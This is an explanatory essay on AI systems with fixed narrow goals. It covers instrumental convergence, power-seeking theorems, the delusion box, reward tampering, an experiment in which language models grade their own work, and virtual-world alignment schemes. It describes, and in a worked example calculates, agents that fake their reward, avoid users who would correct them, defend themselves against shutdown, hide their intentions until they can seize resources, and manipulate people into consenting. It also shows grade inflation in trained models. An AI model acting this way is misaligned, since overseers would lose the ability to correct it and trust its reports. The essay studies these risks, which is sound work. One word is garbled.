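# Goals without means: would an AI with a fixed, narrow goal build virtual worlds, and what limits the harm it could do?

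## What is an AI with a fixed, narrow goal, and what does it need besides the goal?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system with a fixed, narrow goal keeps pursuing one kind of outcome whatever it learns. Philosophers and AI researchers use this idealised system to think about machines far more capable than people. How much harm it could do depends on what its goal leads it to attempt, and on whether it has the machines, materials, skills and helpers to do it. Virtual environments, computed worlds that supply the inputs of whoever is inside them, are a useful test case because some goals would give a system reason to build them on an enormous scale, but it would also need extensive means to do so.

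An agent, here, is anything that chooses its actions to serve a goal. A final goal is one that the agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one that it pursues because it helps to reach a final goal. Money is the usual human example of an instrumental goal, and electricity or staying switched on would be examples for a software agent. Instrumental goals change with circumstances, but final goals tend to stay the same. The philosopher Bostrom (2012) explains in *The Superintelligent Will* that if an agent's final goals change, it will do less in future for the goals it has now, so it has a reason to prevent the change. He allows exceptions, such as an agent that might adopt keeping promises as a new final goal so that others will trust it enough to make deals.

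### Paperclips and the Riemann hypothesis

The best-known example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only final goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* credits the idea to the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The machine makes itself more intelligent so that it can make more paperclips, and eventually turns the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. It has no hostility towards people, but they are made of atoms it can use. Yudkowsky has since explained that he meant a machine whose designers gave it some other goal, but whose internal processes settled on an arbitrary one. Many readers instead take the story to be about a careless order for paperclips. The new name refers to paperclip-shaped molecular squiggles, which avoид this misreading because nobody would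 order them.

Even a goal that can be completed, unlike maximising the number of paperclips, could lead an AI to do great harm. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined an AI that sets out to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 that bears on how often prime numbers occur. As Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) retell it in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, the machine might consume the Earth to build supercomputers that search through proofs more efficiently. Turner (2022) explains in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, that any resources the machine leaves to people for other purposes lower its chance of finding the proof, so a plan that leaves those resources alone gets a lower score. The machine may correctly predict that its designers would be appalled, but their disapproval does not affect the score.

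An agent can behave this way even when its goal specifies a fixed number. Bostrom gives the example of an agent whose final goal is to make 32 paperclips. If its utility is 1 when 32 sound paperclips exist and 0 otherwise, its expected utility is the probability that they exist. Once it has made them, that probability might be 0.99. One round of measuring might raise it to 0.999, and another to 0.9999. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero, so the agent keeps testing and acquiring equipment for the tests, provided that testing involves no loss of utility and no other action would raise its expected utility more. If each test involves even a small loss of utility, the agent stops as soon as the next gain is smaller than that loss.

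A mathematician has now used an AI for Minsky's task. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians had run several checking programs over it by the next day. Anthropic says that in an earlier attempt Claude failed to settle the hypothesis, wrote up a lesser result it had reached on the way, and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

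So the proof did not take a planet's worth of computers. We learn something about the task from this, but little about Minsky's agent, which would value only the proof. Whether any present system fits that description is a separate, empirical question. Williams notes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs at once. Mathematicians can accept that much doubt, but an agent built like the maker of 32 paperclips would have a reason to write another checking program.

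### Why many different goals call for the same means

These stories rest on two general claims, and Bostrom gave both their standard form. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. By that definition, a machine could be brilliant and still have the goal of counting grains of sand, even if a fully rational being would see that counting sand is pointless. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, not which ones engineers are likely to build.

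According to the instrumental convergence thesis, many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain things because they help achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Bostrom discusses survival, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Survival lets an agent keep working toward its goal. With good enough technology, an agent can turn matter and energy into almost anything, including computers and defences. Even an agent whose final goal concerns only one small region of space, he argues, could use the rest of the universe to calculate how best to arrange that region and to guard it.

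Readers tend to overlook his qualifications. Agents that lack the technology to acquire resources easily, or to turn raw matter into useful infrastructure, may often find it not worth using what they have to get more. The same can hold for agents with rivals of similar strength. The incentive to acquire unlimited resources is therefore strongest for an agent that is already very well equipped, and much weaker for one with a few rented servers.

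### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Several researchers have tried to formalize instrumental convergence mathematically. Benson-Tilsen and Soares divide a model universe into regions and give the agent a utility for the state of each, with its total utility being the sum. At every step the agent allocates resources to regions and acts there, and its actions may use up resources or yield new ones. Suppose the agent is indifferent to some region and can extract resources there in a way that recovers the resources used, as a solar panel recovers the energy that went into making it. If the extracted resources would produce more utility elsewhere than the agent could otherwise get, every optimal strategy extracts something from the region. A further theorem shows that an agent that does value the region's state, up to some limit *c*, still extracts resources when the gain elsewhere is greater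 than *c*.

Turner works with an agent that moves between states, each of which carries a reward. Picture a fork with a room on the left, a larger room on the right, and a switch that turns the agent off for good. Each room contains several states, while "off" is a single state with no exit. Now shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way. The best reward lands in one of the rooms more often than on "off", so for most shufflings the optimal behaviour is to avoid the switch. The power of a state *s*, in this framework, is

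Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V\**(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V\**(*s*) is the total reward that the best possible behaviour earns from *s* onwards, *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. States that leave more options open have more power on most reward functions. Turner then goes well beyond the theorems and predicts that most formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world.

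The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, attacks exactly this gap. He separates three claims that writers often run together:

- Certain things would help to achieve many different goals.
- Many intelligent agents would pursue those things.
- Many intelligent agents would pursue them so far that humanity permanently lost control of its future.

Fears of catastrophe depend on the last of these, but Thorstad thinks the theorems support at most something like the other two. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He is unimpressed by the result about indifferent agents, and notes that he cares little for coffee beans and grinds them up every morning. If an agent does value the region where people live, its designers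 choose how much weight to give that region, and they could give it a lot.

He poses a puzzle for the argument from shuffled rewards. He replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same argument shows that most reward functions favour going in. A defender of the theorem can accept this, which would mean there is an easy way to keep dangerous machines occupied. Or the defender can reply that a clever agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike, but then the argument depends on what the agent values rather than on the number of states.

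Thorstad's objection works well against the step from "most possible reward functions" to "the systems that people will build", since engineers do not choose reward functions at random. It is less reassuring about a system that really has one narrow final goal. Such a system lacks, by definition, the other values that keep Thorstad from robbing a bank, and he grants that agents indifferent to humanity would treat it badly. The theorems do not establish how many such systems there will be.

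### Where a goal can point

What an agent would build depends on what its final goal is about. A system that its designers intended to make people happy might end up with any of three final goals.

An AI with a fixed, narrow goal might pursue a reward signal, the number it receives or computes as a measure of success, such as an average satisfaction score. The easiest way to get a high number may be to tamper with the equipment that produces it. An AI with this goal needs access to that equipment, electricity to keep it running, and some protection against people who would undo the tampering.

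The goal might instead concern the state of the outside world. The Alignment Forum gives the example of an AI that tries to increase the number of smiles, as a proxy for happiness, by reshaping human faces or filling the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. Making paperclips is another such goal, and simulated paperclips would not count toward it. An AI with a goal of this kind would need mines, factories and transport.

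Or the goal might concern what people feel and perceive. Then the system needs minds, either living people's or simulated ones, and a way to affect them, such as drugs or virtual worlds.

### What a virtual environment is for

A virtual environment can serve such a system in three ways. It can supply the system's inputs, so that the system observes success whether or not it has succeeded. This is useful only if the goal concerns the signal or the observations themselves, a possibility explored in a 2011 thought experiment about a "delusion box". It can also house people or simulated minds, which makes sense if the goal concerns experiences. Finally, the system can use it to rehearse, for example by simulating a factory or a negotiation before attempting the real thing. Rehearsal could help with almost any goal, including making paperclips.

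The computing a virtual world needs depends on its purpose. Faking a single agent's observations might take little. A world for minds needs more as the number of minds in it grows. A simulation used to rehearse a plan need only be accurate enough to improve the decision at hand. Beyond that point, a paperclip maximiser would do better using the electricity to make paperclips.

Bostrom rejects the idea that a superintelligence without competitors would be content with enough computing to run its own mind and some virtual reality. It could use more resources to run its mind faster and for longer, create more physical or simulated lives, and build backups and defences, and he thinks such projects could easily consume more than one planet. But an agent would pursue any of these projects only if its final goal gave it a reason to. Bostrom's own reasons why a superintelligence might not develop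 a technology include that it has no use for the technology and that development would take too many resources.

### What a plan needs besides a goal

In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the agent picks the feasible strategy with the highest utility. Its goal determines how the strategies rank, but changing the goal doesn't make any new strategy feasible. Feasibility depends on the resources the agent holds at each step. These resources include technology: some actions become available only once the agent has the right machines or techniques, and it can do nothing in a distant region until it has acquired what it needs to get there.

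Outside the model, a plan of any size needs most of the following:

- knowledge of how the thing works
- practical skill, much of which people learn by doing and find hard to write down (tacit knowledge)
- materials of the right kind and purity
- energy, and computing power to go with it
- hands to do the physical work, whether they belong to people or to robots
- time
- freedom from interruption by anyone who might notice and object

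These can partly replace one another. A patient agent can manage with fewer helpers, and one with plenty of money can hire skill that it lacks. A missing skill, resource or technology that nothing else can replace is a capability bottleneck, and it holds up the plan however good the other parts are. For example, a family that wants to drive to the sea may have a sound car, a full tank and a free weekend, but they cannot drive there if nobody can find the key. More petrol would not help them, but a locksmith would, and so would a train. The lost key prevents the drive, but it prevents the trip only if the family has no other way to reach the coast.

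## Would it settle for a virtual version of its goal?

An agent would settle for a virtual version of its goal if that version scored as well as the real thing by the agent's own measure. A convincing fake of a paperclip factory scores the same as a real one if the measure is based on the agent's observations, but it scores nothing if the measure is based on the agent's beliefs about the world and the agent knows the factory is fake.

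In 1954, the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner came across an animal version of this problem. They put electrodes into the brains of rats and let the rats switch on the current by pressing a bar. The rats neglected food to keep pressing. AI researchers call the machine equivalent wireheading. They mostly study it in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which an agent receives a number called the reward for its actions and learns to get more of it.

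### The delusion box

In 2011 Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what a highly capable agent would do if it could rewrite its own inputs. They divide the agent's surroundings into two parts. An inner environment produces observations, as the world does. Each observation then passes through a delusion box, which runs whatever program the agent gives it, and only the output reaches the agent. At every step *t* the agent therefore chooses an ordinary action in the inner environment and also a program *d* for the box. If the inner environment produces the observation *o*ᵉ, the agent receives

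*o*(*t*) = *d*(*o*ᵉ(*t*))

So *d* is a function from observations to observations. At the start it leaves every observation unchanged. Later the agent could change it to turn every picture of an empty warehouse into a picture of a full one. The box stands for any real shortcut of this kind, such as reprogramming the hardware that issues the reward.

The agents in the thought experiment are ideal planners with unlimited computing power. They differ only in their utility functions and in how they weigh the future. The results therefore concern what would be best for such an agent by its own measure, which an actual program might never discover. Ring and Orseau call their results arguments rather than proofs.

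Their reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of each observation, so it can program the box to replace the reward with 1, the highest possible value. First it has to be confident enough that there is a box. Let *P* be the probability it gives to this, and *r* the average reward it expects if there is a box and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least *P* per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most *P* × *r* + (1 − *P*), on the generous assumption that work would earn the full reward in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

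*P* > 1 / (2 − *r*)

If honest work yields an average reward of 0.6, the threshold is about 71%, and if it yields 0.9, about 91%. An agent that explores its surroundings can become as certain as it needs to be, so a high reward for honest work delays the switch but doesn't prevent it.

The goal-seeking agent gets a one-time utility of 1 when its observations pass some test, and each step of delay halves that value. The test depends only on the observations, even though the goal may sound as if it concerns the world. Suppose the shortest series of observations that passes the test takes 3 steps, while doing the job takes 10. Faking is then worth at least *P* / 2³ and working at most 1 / 2¹⁰, so the agent fakes whenever *P* exceeds 1/128, or about 0.8%.

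A third agent earns utility by correctly predicting its next input. A box that always shows the same grey square is perfectly predictable, unlike the world. Once the agent thinks it more likely than not that a box exists, it programs the box with a predictable sequence and stops seeing the world.

Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent gains utility by ruling out possible environments, so it learns most from observations it didn't expect. It learns nothing about the environment behind the box if the box shows only what the agent programmed it to show. They argue that the optimal version, which already knows the true environment, will not consistently use the box, and they expect similar behavior from a version that has to learn its environment. They suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI. But few people would build a machine only to have it learn things,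 and its utility function gives it no reason to protect whatever it investigates.

### Judging success by a model of the world

Most designers would want an agent that does a particular job and stays out of the box. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, looked for one by asking how people manage it. He cares about his dogs but can't see or hear them as he writes, so he relies on his picture of the world to judge that they are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. When he watches a film, he sees things that aren't happening, but he knows they are make-believe and doesn't revise his beliefs about the real world.

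Hibbard's agent computes utility in two steps. It first infers a model *q* of its environment from the history *h* of its actions and observations. It then computes utility from the states in that model. Since it cannot be certain of those states, it takes an average:

*u*(*h*) = Σ *P*(*z* | *h*, *q*) × *u*_q(*h*, *z*)

Here *z* is one possible history of the model's internal states, *P*(*z* | *h*, *q*) is its probability under the model, and the sum is over all possible histories.

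One of his two examples amounts to a switch that the agent can watch but not move. The switch is set at random every four steps, and the agent scores 1 whenever its latest guess matches it. If the agent watches the switch, it gets three guesses in four right and half of the rest, for an average of (3 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875. If it instead overwrote its view of the switch so that its guesses always appeared correct, it would be guessing blindly, and its average would fall to 0.5. The agent leaves its view unaltered because its utility function counts matches with the switch in its model, and it needs a clear view to get those.

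This argument depends on the agent's need for information. Hibbard concedes that in a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would gain nothing by continuing to watch, though it would gain nothing from the delusion box either. He also concedes that two examples don't prove that agents of this kind never delude themselves. And the designers must describe the target before the agent has learned its model. If the goal is that John Smith should be healthy, the agent has to find what matches "John Smith" and "healthy" in its model, and it may fail. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, points out that an agent with a bad enough model has simpler problems than wireheading. For example, a man who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself.

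Hibbard proves that such an agent won't later rewrite its utility function so that fakes would satisfy it, provided that the environment can't read or change the agent's program and that the agent alters itself only for a definite gain. The agent would evaluate the change with its current utility function, which assigns no value to fakes. Bostrom's argument that agents tend to keep their final goals has the same structure.

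The term "paperclip maximiser" could describe two different kinds of machine. One gets its reward from a camera that counts paperclips, so it would get the most reward by putting a picture of paperclips in front of the camera. The other computes its utility from the number of paperclips in its model of the world, so the picture would not increase its utility.

### Tampering with the reward

Reinforcement-learning agents are usually closer to the machine with the camera. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) divides reward tampering into two kinds. An agent can interfere with the program that computes its reward (the reward function), or it can feed that program false information. The delusion box feeds it false information, as would a self-driving car that found a fault in its satellite receiver, used it to appear to have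 arrived, and stopped driving.

That car is hypothetical, but Everitt and colleagues also give a real human example. People build increasingly realistic virtual reality devices partly to fool their own built-in reward functions into responding as if they were somewhere more interesting. This example doesn't quite fit with Hibbard's film. Someone on a virtual roller coaster knows that the room is standing still but is thrilled anyway. Human motivation seems to depend partly on what we perceive and partly on what we believe, which may be why people enjoy wearing the headset but still take it off.

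Everitt and colleagues study the machine case in a small grid world where an agent is meant to push diamonds into a goal area. The agent sees four squares at a time, and the reward function counts the diamonds it sees in the goal area. On certain squares, the agent can add fake diamonds to its view that stay there as it moves. It gets the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

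The agent loses some information by doing this, because the pictures hide the real squares. If the agent and the reward function have separate cameras, the agent can fool the reward function's camera and keep looking through its own, so it loses no information. Ring and Orseau noticed a similar difference between their agents. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents must replace everything they see, so they can no longer see the real environment. The reinforcement-learning agent overwrites only the reward and continues to see and plan as well as before.

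According to Everitt and colleagues, Hibbard's proposal solves the problem if three conditions hold. First, the reward function must be able to determine from the agent's beliefs whether the agent has done the task. Otherwise the agent could put itself in a belief state that the reward function evaluates incorrectly. Second, the agent's observations must at least sometimes show how the task is going. Third, the agent must have no reason to tamper with the model that produces its beliefs, and Everitt and colleagues show how to design such an agent.

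An agent that has no interest in fakes can still be hard to correct. In another version of the grid, the reward function mistakenly rewards collecting rocks, and the user will correct it to reward diamonds if the agent visits. A standard agent changes the settings to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. Everitt and colleagues can remove this incentive by having the agent judge all future outcomes by its current reward function. But if the agent also foresees that a corrected reward function would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. It visits the user and collects diamonds as intended only if its planning ignores that effect.

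### Is an agent that fakes its inputs harmless?

An agent that has retreated into its own box could still be dangerous, even if it seems to need only a little electricity. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that a sufficiently capable system that pursues a fixed objective about outcomes tends to bring about a catastrophe, although most known cases of reward hacking, in which a system earns reward in ways its designers didn't intend, have been benign. The danger is easy to see if the objective is to fill the world with paperclips, but it also exists if the agent only wants to see a high number, because the agent has an interest in making sure that the number stays high.

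Ring and Orseau already describe this interest in the second half of their paper, where the environment can change the agent's code and so end its success. A reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box gets the full reward for as long as its code stays intact, so its possible futures differ only in how long that lasts. Ring and Orseau argue that, in a simplified case, its best behaviour is exactly that of an agent whose only task is to survive. The agent can spend all its ordinary actions on defending itself, because the box leaves them free and working couldn't increase its reward. The goal-seeking agent would blind itself by using the box, so it may first look for a safe state in which to do so. Ring and Orseau mention hiding, negotiating and eliminating threats as ways to reach one.

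Cohen, Hutter and Osborne extended the argument in 2022 to agents that have to discover where their reward comes from. In an explanation for general readers in The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter describe a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera films the display, and the agent's reward is the number the camera sees. The agent's experience so far fits two hypotheses, that the reward follows the display and that it follows the camera. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the lens. The reward matches the paper, so the agent learns that it follows the camera and has no further use for the box or the state of the world it reports.

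The agent still has a use for the camera, which an asteroid, a cosmic ray or a person might damage. It can always spend more energy on making such damage less likely. Bostrom's maker of 32 paperclips keeps testing because it, too, can always make failure less likely. Cohen and Hutter conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth.

This conclusion needs several assumptions:

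- The agent thinks of both hypotheses and has no strong built-in conviction that the display is what matters.
- It can test them without risking much reward, and it is rational enough to do so.
- It plans over a long period.
- It is possible for an agent in its position to gain that much power.
- The agent would beat people in a contest for it.

The last two claims are about means. Cohen and Hutter assume them for a "sufficiently advanced" agent, so we can't learn from their argument how advanced an agent has to be, or what machines and helpers it would need at the start.

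Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, compare an AI trained with rewards to a bear. A trainer can teach a cub tricks by handing it fish, but a grown grizzly can just take the fish. An AI's reward is a number in a computer's memory, and that computer is part of the world the AI acts in. If the AI understands how it was trained, it could conclude that every past success put a high number in that place in memory. If it wrote the number there itself, it would get the maximum reward at every step, even when it could not have done what people asked.

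People would object if they noticed, and they could switch the computer off. The system would also need electricity and replacement parts for as long as it pursued reward. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest that it might take control of much of the economy, and that until it had a workable plan it would do best to behave well and hide its intentions. They call the scenario speculative. It requires a system that is intelligent enough to foresee the distant consequences of its actions, has enough ways of acting on the world, and values rewards far into the future. It also requires training to produce a system that pursues reward in the first place, and whether training would do so is an empirical question.

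If they are right, the size of such a system's virtual environment would be a poor guide to the resources it needs. It could need power stations, chip factories and guards to keep a number safe in memory for a thousand years, even though writing the number takes almost no computing.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers help show when securing the reward is worthwhile. Suppose an agent can do honest work, which gives a reward of 0.6 per step and carries no risk. It can also use a delusion box, which gives a reward of 1 per step, but after each step there is a 1% chance that people discover what it is doing and shut it down for good. Or it can first spend ten steps without reward on securing itself, which cuts the chance of a shutdown to 0.1% per step, and then use the box.

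With a discount factor γ, as in Turner's formula, a reward *k* steps from now counts γᵏ times as much as the same reward now. A plan that pays *r* a step, with a chance *s* of shutdown after each step, has the value

*r* / (1 − γ(1 − *s*))

and if the plan begins with ten unpaid steps, we multiply this by γ¹⁰.

| Plan | Value at γ = 0.99 | Value at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 60 | 6 |
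| Box at once | 50 | 9.2 |
| Secure first, then box | 82 | 3.5 |

The long-sighted agent, with γ = 0.99, secures itself first. The short-sighted one enters the box at once, because it would lose about two thirds of its total discounted reward by going ten steps without any. On average, somebody would shut it down after a hundred steps. It is useless for its task, but it has no reason to take over a power station.

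If the long-sighted agent has no way of securing itself, it does the honest work, which is worth 60, rather than enter the box, which is worth 50. Without the means to defend the box, the agent finds it not worth entering. It would also keep working if it could try to secure itself but would probably fail. If failure means immediate shutdown with no reward, the attempt is worth 82 times the chance of success, which exceeds 60 only if that chance is above about 73%. An agent with a 50% chance would keep working, and from the outside we could not tell it from an agent with no interest in the box. If its chances later rose above that threshold, it would make the attempt, although its goal had not changed.

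A more patient agent may prefer honest work to the box. At γ = 0.999, honest work is worth 600 and the secured box only about 495, because even a 0.1% risk per step adds up over such a long future. If the agent could cut that risk to 0.01% by spending a hundred steps without reward, the box would be worth about 823 and the agent would choose it again. The more the agent values the future, the more complete the protection has to be, which is why Cohen and Hutter's agent builds a fortress around a camera.

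The example favors honest work by assuming that the honest worker is never shut down. Companies often replace AI systems, including those that do their jobs well. If the honest worker also faced a 1% chance of shutdown at each step, its work would be worth only about 30 at γ = 0.99, and the agent would prefer the box even without protection. A promise to keep a well-behaved system running would therefore make honest work more attractive to such an agent, if the agent had reason to believe it.

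### Language models that mark their own work

These arguments describe ideal planners. In November 2025 David Demitri Africa, of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Hans Ethan Ting released an experiment on trained language models that could set their own reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) begins with a small theorem. Suppose an agent can always take an action that yields a reward of 1, and honest actions yield at most some amount below 1. Then the first action is always better, however patient the agent is. Each honest action loses the difference between 1 and its own reward, and the agent can never make up the loss because it could already get the maximum at every later step. The theorem requires that the shortcut always remain available. The agent in the worked example can lose the shortcut through a shutdown, so honest work is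 sometimes the better choice there.

Africa and Ting trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news stories in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. In the control condition, the reward was an external score for the answer. In the second condition, the model also graded itself, but the reward was still the external score. In the third, the model's own grade was its reward. The second and third conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them came from whether the model's own grade set its reward.

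When Llama's own grade was the reward in the summary task, its reward rose to about 0.95, but its summaries scored about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. Grade inflation, which Africa and Ting measure as the average self-awarded grade minus the average external score, reached about 0.92 for summaries and about 0.20 for film reviews. When the grade had no effect on the reward, inflation was still about 0.55 for summaries but near zero or negative for the other two tasks.

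So control over the reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of the inflation in the summary task, and the models' ordinary overconfidence accounts for the rest. Some of that overconfidence may come from how Africa and Ting scored the summaries. They used ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference text, and even a good summary usually scores well below 1. A model that gave a decent summary 0.7 would therefore count as overconfident. The fall in the quality of Llama's summaries is also less surprising than it sounds, since nothing in the third condition's training rewarded a good summary. Mistral still got about 75% of its sums right in that condition while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may pursue both the task and the grade, but Mistral may just have kept a skill it already had.

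The experiment supports the first part of the theory. If a system can write its own reward, training pushes it to write high numbers, whether or not it does the task. The experiment provides no evidence about the second part. The models did not have to discover the shortcut, as the agent with the camera does, because the prompt asked them for a grade every time. They also could not lose the shortcut or do anything to protect it. A model can learn to write "1" without understanding why this increases its reward, but it would need that understanding to plan to defend the reward.

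Trained agents can also take the shortcut when an ideal planner would not. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reports experiments with a reward that works like hunger. Agents earn reward by relieving a need, but the total they can collect has a firm upper limit. Despite this limit, in both tasks tested, agents trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, relieved their needs and ended their episodes without solving the task. Solving it would have earned them the most reward at every setting checked. A modest penalty for the reset was enough to bring the agents back to the task.

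## When would it build virtual worlds for people, and what would that take?

An AI might build virtual worlds for people if its goal concerns their experiences. It could improve those experiences by changing the physical world, or by moving people into a virtual world and changing that instead. An agent that fakes its own inputs needs a virtual environment only for itself.

### When a virtual world beats the physical one

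The computed world is the better choice for such a system if three conditions hold:

- The goal concerns experiences, rather than the physical events that usually cause them.
- The people in the virtual world count towards the goal. If they are simulated themselves, simulated people have to count.
- Computing an experience takes fewer resources than arranging matter to produce one that scores as well.

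Suppose the goal is for everyone to enjoy a view of the sea. Coastline is limited, but a headset can show the sea to anybody. Headsets wouldn't help if the goal were for everyone to live by the sea.

We can put the conditions into one comparison. Let *q* be the score that an average life earns by the system's own measure, and *c* the resources it uses up. Let *w* be the weight that the goal gives to someone in the virtual world, where 1 means as much as a person outside and 0 means nothing. With v for virtual and p for physical, a system with limited resources gets more from the virtual world if

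*w* × *q*ᵥ / *c*ᵥ > *q*ₚ / *c*ₚ

If *w* is 0, a virtual life scores nothing, so no saving in resources would justify moving people into virtual worlds. If *w* is 1 and a virtual life scores the same as a physical one while using a tenth of the resources, the system has a reason to move everyone. If its score also rises with the number of people, it can use the resources it saves to create more of them.

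A paperclip maximiser meets none of these conditions, so it would use simulation only for planning. Suppose simulating a new furnace uses the electricity needed to make 1,000 paperclips and has a 1% chance of revealing a change that yields a million more. The simulation is worth 10,000 paperclips on average, so the machine runs it. It would skip a finer simulation that uses the same electricity but has only a 0.01% chance of revealing such a change, because that simulation is worth only 100 paperclips on average.

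### Friendship and ponies

*Friendship is Optimal*, a 2012 story by a writer who uses the name Iceman, is about an AI that meets all three conditions. According to TV Tropes, a wiki about fiction, the toy company Hasbro commissions an online game set in the world of My Little Pony. Hanna, an AI expert who runs the game studio, builds an AI to play the ponies' ruler, Princess Celestia, and gives it one basic drive, which is to satisfy everybody's values "through friendship and ponies". Players must consent to everything it does to them. The AI, Celest-A.I., goes on to upload humanity, copying people's minds into its computers, where they live as ponies.

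The need for consent does little to stop the AI from uploading people. As TV Tropes points out, it knows so much about psychology, and gains so much influence over the physical world, that it could arrange events until almost anyone would agree. It tells the studio's employees only what it believes to be true, but it chooses which truths to tell and when. Each upload also leaves fewer people in the physical world, which gives those who remain more reason to go.

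By the end, the AI is harvesting all the matter in the universe, and TV Tropes contributors wonder how many other species it has destroyed on the way. Its drive protects only those it counts as "everybody". It treats everything else as material for more computers, as a paperclip maximiser would treat it as material for paperclips.

According to *MLP*, an essay on the My Little Pony fandom, readers split about evenly on whether this ending is a utopia or a horrifying dystopia, and typically felt that it would be hell but still better than the world today. Nobody reacts that way to the paperclip story. A narrow goal that refers to people's values can preserve much of what people care about, even when the AI reads it literally.

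The story is generous about means. The AI begins with a popular game and a company to run it, and uploading works.

### Brains outside the simulation

In a cruder design, people live in a virtual world without being uploaded. Their brains stay outside the simulation and control their avatars, so the computer doesn't have to simulate thought. It doesn't have to simulate atoms either, because the world is made of polygons and textures, as in a video game.

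The design is attractive because such a world could match the way people already think. People care about friends, houses and living things, but an AI acts on matter, where the boundaries of such things blur. In the virtual world, programmers could make every object either definitely alive or definitely lifeless. People could then describe a good life in everyday terms, as a game designer does, without having to define "friend" in terms of physics. A powerful AI would take this description as its goal and rebuild reality until the world's conscious experiences matched it, with no hidden suffering anywhere else.

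Residents could not study fundamental physics, because their world would have none, and they could do little to redesign their own minds. If the designers let residents change the AI's goal later, the AI might manipulate their choice, but otherwise today's mistakes become permanent. The goal also still needs one hard translation into physics, because the AI must be able to tell which arrangements of matter are conscious. The design makes most sense as a lower bound, a future worse than the best possible one but much better than extinction.

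### A universe for each person

The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019), in *Personal Universes*, takes the idea furthest. He divides the problem of aligning AI with humanity into three parts: learning what each person values, combining everyone's values, and building a system that acts on the result. He assumes somebody will solve the first. He thinks the second is probably impossible without sacrificing some people's interests, so he proposes to skip it. Each person would get their own simulated universe, which a superintelligent AI would continually adjust to that person's values alone.

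The universe need not be pleasant or fair. Its owner could be a king, a slave or a villain, and could undo actions they regret. People could visit one another's universes. Those who agreed on a set of values could share one, with the option of a "divorce". Yampolskiy suggests a Universal Turing Test, which a universe passes when its user cannot tell it from physical reality.

People could enter as software, or they could keep their bodies while robots looked after them. Software people are easier to back up, alter and reset to an earlier memory, but people who keep their bodies have a better claim to be the same individuals as before. Either way, Yampolskiy thinks it would probably be best if they forgot they were in a simulation, so that they don't come to feel that nothing around them is real.

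Yampolskiy counts it as an advantage that if the AI fails, the damage stays inside the simulation. That may be true of an AI that controls only what happens in one simulated universe, but his scheme also needs a superintelligence in the physical world to run the hardware, share out resources and stop people with extreme preferences from sabotaging everyone else. If that system failed, it could harm every resident at once, and none of them could repair it. He lists this risk among his concerns and leaves the security of the hardware to future work.

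He also describes the scheme as strictly better for everyone except those who want other people's values to be served less well, which is too strong. Parents who want their actual children to be happy do not get what they want from convincing copies, because their preference, like Hibbard's concern for his dogs, is about the world. They could share a universe with their children, but then the family would have to compromise, which the scheme was meant to avoid.

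### What counts as a person?

All three designs depend on words such as "people", "values" and "consent", and a system with a fixed goal pursues whatever its definitions of those words cover. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls it "perverse instantiation" when a system fulfils the wording of its goal in a way its makers never intended. For example, an AI with the goal of making people happy might upload their minds, record a minute of bliss and replay it for ever.

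Suppose the AI's goal is for humans to control their own virtual worlds. It could kill everyone alive, grow new people in vats who meet its definition of "human" but want only what takes the least computing power, and give them the controls. It could also give the controls to whichever living people are easiest to manipulate. "Control" is as hard to define as "human", since no simple pattern of atoms or pixels identifies a person who is in charge of their surroundings. And an AI that supplies everything people see and hear can change what they want, so their consent is weak evidence that they are in control.

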